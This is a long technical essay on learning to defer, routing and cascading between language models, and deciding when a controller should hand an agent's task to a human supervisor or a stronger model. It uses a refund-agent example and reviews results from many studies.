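The optimal rule may send a supervisor more cases than one person can decide. Suppose 100 requests arrive and the supervisor has time for 20. The requests include 20 delivery disputes, on which the agent is right 60% of the time and the supervisor 65%, and 20 warranty claims, on which the agent is right 80% of the time and the supervisor 98%. A controller that starts with the cases the agent is least confident about sends the delivery disputes and gains one correct decision on average. A controller that starts with the cases where the difference in accuracy is largest sends the warranty claims and gains 3.6.

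The shop can apply such a limit by raising *g*, the penalty for a hand-off, until the supervisor can handle the day's hand-offs. In the clothing tests, higher penalties for consulting experts raised the share of images the classifier handled itself from 77.4% to 93.6%. *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the rule after training to keep the share of hand-offs below a cap. It also covers receivers that charge per request or are sometimes unavailable. In its system, the first model is fixed, but the rule and the receiving model can be trained. This could suit a shop that can't change its agent but can train a specialist model to support it.

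The records the shop needs are often incomplete, because a supervisor has normally judged only the cases that someone sent. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to fill the gap, using a simulated annotator who was right on 95.2% of images. They had the annotator's answers for 5,000 images and only the correct labels for 50,000 more. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions in place of the missing records for the other 50,000. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images and handed over about half of them. A system that compared separate confidence estimates was right on 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. The method only requires predicting whether the receiver would be right, which is easier than predicting the receiver's answer.

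*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes Probabilistic L2D, a more recent method by Nguyen and colleagues. The method uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating missing annotations and refitting the model to those estimates, and includes limits on each expert's workload in the same calculation. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* instead proposes a rule based on conformal prediction that requires no training.

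A controller can also learn while it works. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the available experts can change from one case to the next, their accuracy can drift, and the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right. It occasionally picks an available option at random, because otherwise it might never discover that a neglected expert is good. Under the paper's assumptions, the total excess loss over the best fixed rule of the same type grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) after *T* cases, so the bound on the average excess per case halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. A shop using this method would knowingly send some refund requests to whoever seems less likely to get them right, so it might allow random choices only for small sums.

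### CoDoC, an early test in medical imaging

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) applied two-stage deferral to medical images before language-model agents were in wide use. Its system, CoDoC, takes only the confidence score of a diagnostic AI that nobody can modify. CoDoC learns from past cases that include this score, the clinicians' decision and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. It identifies the score ranges in which clinicians are more reliable than the AI, and defers to them when a new score falls in one of those ranges.

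The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. English screening uses two readers, with a possible third opinion. Compared with this, CoDoC reduced false positives by a reported 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' work by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. More detailed figures in the 2022 preprint suggest that false positives fell by somewhat less, about a fifth, as the share of women without cancer whom the system correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%.

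CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, although it had no information about age. It also improved results for each reader whose decisions were not in its training data. A shop with too few records for each supervisor might likewise be able to pool them. With fewer than 1,000 cases for tuning, smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores worked better on new cases than searching directly for the best thresholds.

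The results for tuberculosis were less favourable. Dvijotham and colleagues combined radiologists with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from Dhaka. CoDoC improved three of the systems, reducing false positives by 5% to 15%, but did not improve the two strongest. To test whether any rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed as many as ten score ranges for deferral and fitted the rule to the test cases. There was almost no gain, even with this unfair advantage.

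A shop can run the same check before building a controller. If the most flexible rule barely improves results on the data used to fit it, the chosen signal can't identify cases where the supervisor would do better. Another signal might, such as the type of product or the number of failed tool calls.

All of these tests used stored images and simulated workflows. The clinicians had read the images earlier, and no AI had selected which ones they would read. A clinician who receives only the cases that are difficult for an AI may work more slowly, more carefully or less accurately than those clinicians did. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefit.

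### What agents still need

Most research on learning to defer deals with single decisions, such as how to read a mammogram or label a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, selects 63 papers on learning to defer, but it concentrates on models that classify or predict and discusses language models only briefly. In a 2026 thesis summary, Montreuil notes that most methods ignore how data and experts change over time. He adds that routing between language models typically assigns a whole query to one model, and he lists switching models during an answer as work in progress. Shaikh's method, which lets a small model hand over partway through an answer, is one of the few exceptions.

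Handing over in the middle of a task changes what the controller has to estimate. For a single decision, the supervisor's chance of success depends only on the case. Partway through a task, it also depends on what the agent has already done. A supervisor might resolve 95% of warranty claims from the start, but only 80% after the agent has promised the customer a refund in writing. The controller would need the probability of success for each party from the current state onwards:

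hand over if *p*(state) < *q*(state) − *g*/*L*

The training data for this rule are hard to get because only one party can finish a live refund. If the agent completes the task, the log doesn't show what the supervisor would have achieved from step 8, and if the supervisor takes over, it doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered. Past hand-offs are also a biased sample, because they happened when a customer complained or a rule triggered. To learn *q*(state), a shop would have to hand over some tasks at random steps, or copy the state of a run into a test system and let the supervisor finish it there. Copying is practical for software repairs but difficult for conversations, because the shop would have to simulate the customer.

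One decision in a refund task does resemble the problems these methods already solve. Just before the payment, the agent has to choose between a refund, a replacement part and a refusal, and the shop can often find out later which was right. A gate at that point could use the two-stage rule. To provide training data, the supervisor could decide a random sample of past requests using the same records the agent had. If the supervisor's accuracy is near 90%, a sample of 100 warranty claims would measure it to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large difference from the agent but not one of 2 or 3 points. If the difference is small, the shop could leave the decision with the agent, because the supervisor's time would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

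## Passing work from a cheaper model to a stronger one

If the refund agent runs on a small language model, the shop may be able to pass difficult cases to a larger one for much less than a supervisor's time would cost. It can do this with a router, which picks a model before any work starts, or with a cascade, which calls the large model only if the small one's attempt looks inadequate.

### Routing, cascading and combining them

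Cascades of language models became attractive because prices differ so much. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that fees for popular models differed by as much as a factor of 100. Its cascade learned which models to use for which queries, and matched the performance of the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derive both methods from one rule, which resembles the earlier one for choosing among several experts. The controller picks the model with the highest

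*q* − *λc*

where *q* is the estimated quality of the model's answer, *c* is its cost and *λ* sets how much quality a unit of money has to buy. Suppose the small model has an estimated quality of 0.80 and costs €0.01, the large one has 0.95 and costs €0.10, and *λ* is 2 per euro. The small model wins by 0.78 to 0.75. If its answer then looks poor and the estimate falls to 0.40, the large model's 0.75 is worth paying for.

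Their combined method, cascade routing, revises the estimates after every attempt and can then stop or call any remaining model, whereas an ordinary cascade has to go through the models in a fixed order. Its benefit depended on the estimates. On software repairs with ten models, where tests showed for certain whether an attempt had worked, cascade routing scored 54.2 on a measure of quality across budgets, compared with 40.5 for routing and 38.5 for an ordinary cascade. On mathematics and coding questions, the type of question was enough to pick the right specialist model, so routing did as well as cascade routing. On general questions with noisy estimates, cascade routing gained little more than 1 point over the best alternative. A cascade is therefore worth its extra cost only if checking an attempt gives the controller much more information than reading the request does.

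For agents, a controller can often learn very little from the request alone. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a router on 2,000 coding tasks to predict from the description whether a small model would succeed. It was right on 99.55% of its training examples, but on the test tasks it chose the small model only once. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that one bug report can stem from a typing error and a similar one from a fault that runs through several modules. In their system, the small model explores for three turns, and a classifier then uses those turns to decide whether to continue or to restart with the large model. They score routers on a scale where 0 is no better than dividing the tasks at random and 1 is the large model's success rate at the small model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, their router scored 0.78, about 0.15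 more than a version that used only the bug report.

A team without labelled outcomes could try the method in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which chooses between a single model call and a full agent. It runs both on a small set of questions, stores the answers and times, and shows the routing model the stored examples most similar to each new question. This took 60.6% less time than always using the agent, though the stored set had only 87 questions.

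### The break-even point

Let *c₁* be the average cost of a run with the small model, *c₂* the cost with the large one, and *e* the share of tasks that the cascade escalates. If every escalated task restarts from scratch, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model throughout when

*c₁* + *e c₂* < *c₂*, which is the same as *e* < 1 − *c₁*/*c₂*

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs for coding agents built on two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rows of the table follow from the paper's costs and success rates, assuming the check is free and never makes a mistake.

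| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, cost per task | $0.40 | $0.06 |
| Large model, cost per task | $0.72 | $0.47 |
| Break-even share of escalations | 44% | 87% |
| Tasks the small model fails | 39% | 41% |
| Cascade with a perfect check, cost per task | $0.68 | $0.25 |
| Saving over the large model | 5% | 46% |

The Claude models are close in cost partly because Haiku took 80 steps per task and Opus only 31. A cascade from Haiku to Opus costs more than Opus alone if it escalates more than about 44% of tasks. Even if the check catches every failure, a false-alarm rate above about 8% is enough to pass that limit. A cascade of the GPT models could have many more false alarms and still cost less than the stronger model alone.

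The limit is higher if the controller can abandon a bad attempt early. If the abandoned part costs *a*, the condition becomes

*e* < (*c₂* − *c₁*) / (*c₂* − *c₁* + *a*)

In the Claude runs, Haiku's work up to the switch cost about $0.18 on average, which would raise the limit from 44% to 64%. Both formulas leave out the cost of the check and assume that escalated tasks cost no more than the others. Difficult tasks usually cost more, so the real limits are probably lower.

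### When the small model's confidence is enough

Many cascades escalate a case whenever the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule, although it ignores the large model, is the best possible one if the large model improves the chance of a right answer more on cases where the small model is less likely to be right.

The earlier example of delivery disputes and warranty claims does not meet this condition, because the supervisor helps least in the cases where the agent is least confident.

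Jitkrittum and colleagues produced three failures of this kind with image classifiers:

- **A specialist as the large model.** The larger classifier had learned from all the dog photographs in a collection but only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. The confidence rule also sent it pictures of other things, which it handled badly.
- **Noisy labels.** Some classes had random labels in the training data. Both classifiers did equally badly on them, so escalating those images was a waste.
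- **Shifted inputs.** The training data had ten times as many images of some classes as of others, while the test had equal numbers. The larger classifier coped better with the rare classes, but the confidence rule couldn't take this into account.

In all three settings, a small network trained to predict the difference between the classifiers did better than the confidence rule. It used only the small classifier's output, so the decision didn't require running the large one. Without a specialist, noise or a shift, the network gained little or nothing. It could also overfit: when the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, one version of the network did well on the data used to fit it but failed on new images. A team with two general-purpose models could therefore start with the confidence rule, and fit a learned rule if it adds a specialist.

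### Mistakes that both models make

Escalation doesn't help when the stronger model repeats the cheaper one's mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often this happens when models grade texts against written criteria. The cheap graders were Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The expensive graders were three language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much.

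For Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often, at 94.8%. Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that several people had rated.

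A cascade can be more accurate than its large model only if it keeps cases that the small model gets right and the large one would have gotten wrong. There were few such cases, and even with thresholds chosen on the test data, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

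Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, aimed only to keep a strong model's accuracy at a lower price. The cheaper model, Jev, chose the better of two answers, and GPT-6 took over when Jev's confidence was below a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, the combined system passed 31% to GPT-6, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Jev costs less than 1% of what GPT-6 does, so the pairs passed to GPT-6 must have cost more than the average pair for it to judge.

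On two new kinds of work, where Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, but it still saved a quarter of the cost. The researchers had set the escalation thresholds from 100 labelled examples per kind of work, using a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead of the observed rate. In their earlier data, using the lower bound had cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Labelled examples from the same kind of work seem to be necessary, because in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a threshold tuned on other data escalated nothing on one benchmark.

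These studies cover graders rather than agents, but a shop that uses a large model to check a small one has the same problem. If both models confidently accept the same forged receipts, checking receipts against the order database would probably help the shop more than paying for a larger model.

### What the receiver inherits

So far, the large model has always restarted from scratch, but it could also continue from where the small one stopped. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues compared ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that show whether a repair works. They switched between the small and large models in both directions, at seven points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the first model's usual run length for tasks of that difficulty. The receiver always got the edited files, along with one of four versions of the history: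 all of it, a summary by the first model, a summary by the receiver, or none. The study included 58,000 runs, counting those of each model alone.

The next table gives averages for switches to the large model, counting only tasks that lasted long enough to reach the switch. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between the small and large models' success rates that switching recovered.

| Small to large | Claude: solved | Cost | Gap closed | GPT: solved | Cost | Gap closed |
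|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 0% | 58.7% | $0.06 | 0% |
| Large model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.47 | 100% |
| Abandon and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 100% |
| Full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 47% | 67.5% | $0.36 | 36% |
| Summary by small model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 60% | 68.8% | $0.27 | 40% |
| Summary by large model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 49% | 68.8% | $0.43 | 40% |
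| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 64% | 79.7% | $0.50 | 84% |

Passing on the full history closed less than half of the gap for both pairs. For the Claude pair, it was also the most expensive option. After Haiku's $0.18 of work, continuing with Opus cost about $1.43, though Opus could have done the whole task for $0.72. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much as it did with Haiku's summary, because Haiku's long history was in the context. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90 in total and solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from separate runs of the two models, assuming that the large model would do as well after a restart as it does alone.

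Dropping the history and keeping the files raised the success rate by 3.1 points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4), compared with passing on everything. The small model's reasoning seems to have misled the large one. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised the success rate only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%.

Restarting still solved more tasks than any way of continuing. For the GPT pair, restarting cost $0.01 more than continuing from the files and had a solve rate 4 points higher. For the Claude pair, continuing from the files looks $0.09 cheaper than restarting. That saving is doubtful because continuing from the files cost $0.94 in another comparison on slightly different tasks.

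When the large model started and the small one finished, the history was useful.

| Large to small | Claude: solved | Cost | Gap closed | GPT: solved | Cost | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 0% | 63.6% | $0.05 | 0% |
| Large model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 100% | 85.8% | $0.47 | 100% |
| Full history | 65.6% | $0.51 | 50% | 81.0% | $0.41 | 79% |
| Summary by large model | 66.8% | $0.52 | 56% | 79.8% | $0.43 | 72% |
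| Summary by small model | 63.7% | $0.53 | 42% | 80.4% | $0.42 | 75% |
| Files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 28% | 75.4% | $0.43 | 53% |

In the Claude pair, the small model took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch when it had only the files as when it had the large model's summary. In the GPT pair, it took twice as many. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses the term "handoff debt" for this extra effort, which a receiver has to make when it can't see enough of the earlier work.

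What is passed to the large model matters at least as much as when the switch happens. With the full history, switching at one of the three earliest switch points closed 18 more points of the gap for Claude and 14 more for GPT than switching at one of the four latest. Dropping the history closed 17 more points for Claude and 48 more for GPT than keeping it.

The comparison of the four versions used one benchmark and two model families, with one run per task in each configuration. The costs depend on what providers charge for text a model has already read. The results also varied with difficulty. On the hardest Claude tasks, about 24 per comparison, both summaries and the files-only version were cheaper than Opus alone and closed 65% to 74% of the gap.

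### Other tasks and other models

Li and colleagues found the same difference between the two directions in *AgentBaton*, with other models and two other benchmarks. On long programming tasks, the small model Qwen3.8-27B did the first 30% of its usual run, then handed over to Kimi K3. With the full history in its context, Kimi solved 47.8% of tasks at $7.77 each. With the history in a searchable log file instead, it solved 62.0% at $4.45. Working alone, Kimi solved 73.5% at $4.73.

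In the other direction, a small detector decided when the large model had done enough for a small one to finish. Over 11 pairs of models, this cut costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of 22 comparisons, the success rate changed by less than 5% of its original value. The savings are partly due to Li and colleagues counting Qwen, which can run on a local computer, as free. But handing over from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is not free, still cut the cost by 70.5% and raised the success rate from 67.3% to 76.1%. The large models were poor at making this decision themselves. When prompted to hand over at a suitable point, Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in six.

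In a customer conversation, unlike a software repair, the requirements arrive gradually. Ganz and colleagues tested handoffs on 535 tasks that revealed one requirement per turn, always passing on the full history. Switching from Haiku to Opus closed 86% of the gap between the two models and kept 36% of the possible saving, probably because Opus was running when the last requirement arrived. On 200 questions that required web research, switching from Luna to Sol closed 95.8% of the gap but cost more than abandoning the attempt and restarting.

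Results can also depend on which two models are paired. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), switching models for only the last turn of a dialogue changed the success rate on one benchmark by −8 to +13 percentage points. Repeated hand-offs can also lose progress. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of eight agents, each relying on notes from the one before. The chains got only as far as a single agent did in 2.5 to 4.1 rounds, and most of the loss came from repeatedly compressing the notes.

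The refund agent usually can't restart once it has written to the customer. The large model needs the customer's messages, the tool results, and a record of what the agent has done and promised, but it may do better without the small model's reasoning. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) includes such a format, called structured state, which lists facts, commitments, earlier actions and remaining work. Ordinary code could compile much of this from the log. If the small model has misread the warranty, the large one would get the warranty text and any promise already made to the customer, but not the reasoning behind the mistake.

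## Choosing the moment to step in during a long task

In the coding experiments by Ganz and colleagues, early hand-offs recovered more of the gap between two models than late ones. But the controller has the least evidence early in a run about whether the agent will fail. Each further step adds evidence but takes time and money. This is an optimal-stopping problem, in which the controller must decide after every step whether to act on the evidence it has or wait for more.

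### Updating the estimate

Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 is the classic solution. An inspector examines items from a batch one at a time and, after each one, calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. The inspector rejects the batch if this ratio is high, accepts it if the ratio is low, and otherwise examines another item.

Shaikh applies this idea to a model that can hand over to a stronger one partway through its work. The controller starts with the model's usual success rate and updates the odds of success after every step:

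new odds = old odds × P(signal if the run will succeed) / P(signal if the run will fail)

Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of handling the coffee machine case correctly, or odds of 4 to 1. Its next step is to compare the order with the warranty record. The two records agree in 90% of runs that end well and in 20% of runs that end badly. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving 18 to 1, or a 94.7% chance of success. A conflict multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, giving 1 to 2, or a 33.3% chance.

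The formula treats the signals as independent given the outcome. Signals from real agents often repeat the same evidence, which makes the estimate overconfident.

### The value of waiting

With the earlier costs (€100 for an error, €5 for a hand-off, and a supervisor who is right 95% of the time), a controller that compared only finishing the case at 80%, for €20, with handing it over now, for €10, would hand over. Now suppose that checking the warranty record first costs €0.50. The records agree 76% of the time, and the agent then goes ahead at an expected cost of €5.26. They conflict 24% of the time, and the supervisor then takes over for €10. The average cost is

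0.50 + 0.76 × 5.26 + 0.24 × 10 = €6.90

Waiting for the check therefore saves €3.10, because the shop pays for a supervisor only when the records conflict. The check doesn't make success more likely, since the estimate is still 80% on average.

Working backwards from the last step gives a threshold for every point in the task. The controller hands over the task when the estimate is below the threshold for that point. The table assumes up to two checks, each with the same cost and reliability.

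| Checks left | Threshold that ignores future evidence | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The middle column is *q* − *g*/*L* + *nκ*/*L*, where *n* is the number of steps left and *κ* is the cost of each. Shaikh proves that, if the signals are independent, the best policy is a threshold that can change over time. The threshold doesn't have to rise. For example, if one more step costs more than a hand-off, the controller should hand off immediately.

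Shaikh also assumes that waiting doesn't change the receiver's chance of success. That may not hold for a refund agent. In the earlier example, a written promise to the customer cut the supervisor's chance of success from 95% to 80%. If the agent made such a promise during the check, a hand-off after the records turned out to conflict would cost €25, and waiting would cost €10.50 on average, slightly more than handing over immediately. The controller can wait while the agent reads records, but it should decide before the agent commits the shop to anything.

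In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step tasks, the best schedule handed over 40% of cases and gave the right answer in 96.0%. The rule that ignored future evidence handed over 68%, cost more and was right in 93.4%. A constant threshold tuned on the same simulation was right in 95.8% of cases at the same cost as the best schedule, so a team could reasonably start with a constant threshold. Bad signals did more damage, with accuracy falling from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of failing runs produced the same signals as successful ones. The controller also handed over fewer cases under those conditions.

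Shaikh's test on real models used one small code cascade, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote short programs and could hand over to the 7B version partway through an answer. On 257 tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The AUROC of the success estimate rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. With a constant threshold, the controller handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model did alone. Deciding only after the small model had finished its answer gave about the same accuracy as handing over partway, but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These figures count tokens from both models equally, but the large model's tokens are more expensive, so the cascade would still cost more money than the small model alone. The test didn't include the time-varying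 threshold or any tool use.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

*E-valuator* (2025) uses a relative of Wald's test to limit the chance that a controller checking every step will ever raise a false alarm during a run. It calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold of 1/*α* keeps the chance of ever interrupting a successful run to at most *α*, however long the run lasts.

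With *α* at 5%, the limit is 20. In the refund example, conflicting records are eight times as likely in a failing run, so one conflict would not raise an alarm, but two in a row would, because 8 × 8 = 64 exceeds the limit. In practice, the controller has to estimate the ratio from past runs. A separate set of successful runs can then be used to set the limit, although this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

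In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent that has learned by imitating an expert. The agent compares its next action with the choices of several other policies that also fit the expert's examples, and stops at the first disagreement, so it doesn't need a probability of failure. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of these policies is enough even if the environment has changed, provided there are recordings of the situations the expert meets in the new one.

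### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Neither type of rule checks whether stepping in will improve the result. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained as a critic to predict after each step whether a run will fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the controller intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append let the action run and added a message telling the agent that the critic predicted failure and that it should reconsider. Agents could take up to 15 actions per task, and the controller could intervene up to three times. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each intervention with raw and with recalibrated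 probabilities.

They tested three agents on 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks involving research and tool use, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The table shows success rates averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Agent alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
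| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best variant cut MiniMax's success on HotpotQA by about 26 points. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, although the critic was trained only on data from the other two benchmarks.

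Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would have solved almost immediately. In one run, Qwen immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the controller intervened three times and the agent used up its steps on searches without submitting an answer. For MiniMax on HotpotQA, the share of questions without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

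Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for the critic, between 0.4 and 0.9, with Qwen on HotpotQA, and all of them did worse than no controller. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than the small one. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Explanations written for the specific case raised Qwen's success with the append method from 49.7% to 54.0%, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

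The critic's AUROC of 0.94 is misleading about how it behaved in use. In one pass through 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly, but the controller intervened at least three times on 78. Qwen could answer at least 36 of those 78 alone, so the false-alarm rate was at least 62% (36 of 58).

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the accuracy of the prediction. Their estimate for a perfect critic supports this only in part. If the controller had used rollback only on runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotpotQA, so even a perfect critic would bring only a small gain. But it would have prevented MiniMax's collapse, turning a 26-point loss into a 4-point gain.

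### Recoveries and disruptions

To compare an agent with and without a controller, let *p* be the share of tasks it fails alone. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that succeed with the controller, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that fail with it. The controller adds *p·r* successes and removes (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

change in success rate = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

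This is positive when *p·r* + *p·d* > *d*, which means

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In the pass where Qwen answered 58 questions correctly and 42 wrongly, the controller recovered 7 of the wrong answers and disrupted 11 of the right ones. So *r* was 17%, *d* was 19% and the break-even failure rate was 53%. Qwen's failure rate was only 42%, so using the controller left it with four fewer correct answers.

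On ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks. The failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The break-even point was 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula favoured intervening. The expected gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. The best variant gained 2.8 points on the full 202 tasks. The direction was right, but the pilot overstated the gain.

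The formula always gets the direction right on the runs that supplied *r* and *d*, because it recounts the same results. It can predict results on new tasks only if the rates from a pilot carry over to them, which Vasudev and colleagues checked only within ALFWorld. Some of their other figures are unreliable. Their combined counts for GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA and GAIA show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a large gain, but none of the four variants beat GLM alone on either benchmark.

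### Interventions that do better

In both of that study's interventions, the same agent had to carry on without the controller telling it what was wrong. Repairs can work much better when they identify the problem. Dubey rolled runs back and named the check that had failed, which recovered 45% of wrong runs without breaking any correct ones.

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained HiSentinel, a controller that checks each of a coding agent's actions before it runs. It can let the action through, hold it and suggest a specific correction, or pause for a person. To label the training data, a model read what happened after each action and judged whether intervening would have helped the task. Zhao and colleagues compared HiSentinel with SWE-PRM, which gives the agent feedback every five steps. Both controllers used a model with 1.7 billion parameters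 and supervised Qwen3-Coder on the same 50 software issues. The rates in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Controller | Issues solved | Recoveries | Disruptions | *r* | *d* | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-PRM | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3% | 40% | 93% |
| HiSentinel | 22 | 8 | 1 | 23% | 7% | 23% |

The break-even point moved from 93% to 23% even though the agent and the tasks stayed the same, which contradicts Vasudev and colleagues' view that *r* and *d* depend mostly on the agent. HiSentinel intervened almost as often as SWE-PRM, 242 times against 284, so its advantage didn't come from intervening far less often. Two versions with weaker training raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and solved only 17 and 18 issues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a coding agent can sometimes recognise a low-risk false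 alarm and carry on, whereas a flawed action that the controller misses will run.

Replacing the agent changes the calculation even more. Suppose a controller catches 80% of failing refunds, with false alarms on 10% of good ones, and hands them all to a supervisor who is right 95% of the time. The recovery rate, the share of failing refunds that get fixed, is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. The disruption rate, the share of good refunds that get spoiled, is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Stepping in then raises the success rate whenever the agent fails more than about 0.7% of the time, though the shop still has to pay for the supervisor. The harm in *The Intervention Paradox* is mainly a risk of interrupting an agent and then leaving it in charge.

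A stronger model can also take over a single action. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to review the tool calls of GPT-5 nano in simulated retail conversations. The reviewer could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer for information. The researchers randomized whether each call was reviewed, which let them estimate the effect of reviewing each kind of call from one set of 2,280 conversations. Reviewing order cancellations and item changes raised the success rate, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. They then tested nine policies that each reviewed one type of call, with 456 new runs per policy, and the estimated gain was positive for all nine. The shop could use the same method to decide which of its agent's actions to review.

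### When the agent will correct itself

A controller can be wrong to step in even when it detects a real error, because the agent may correct the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a controller may need to wait longer before interrupting a better agent.

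Waiting also has risks, since a controller that waited for obvious trouble would usually step in too late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of these runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16.

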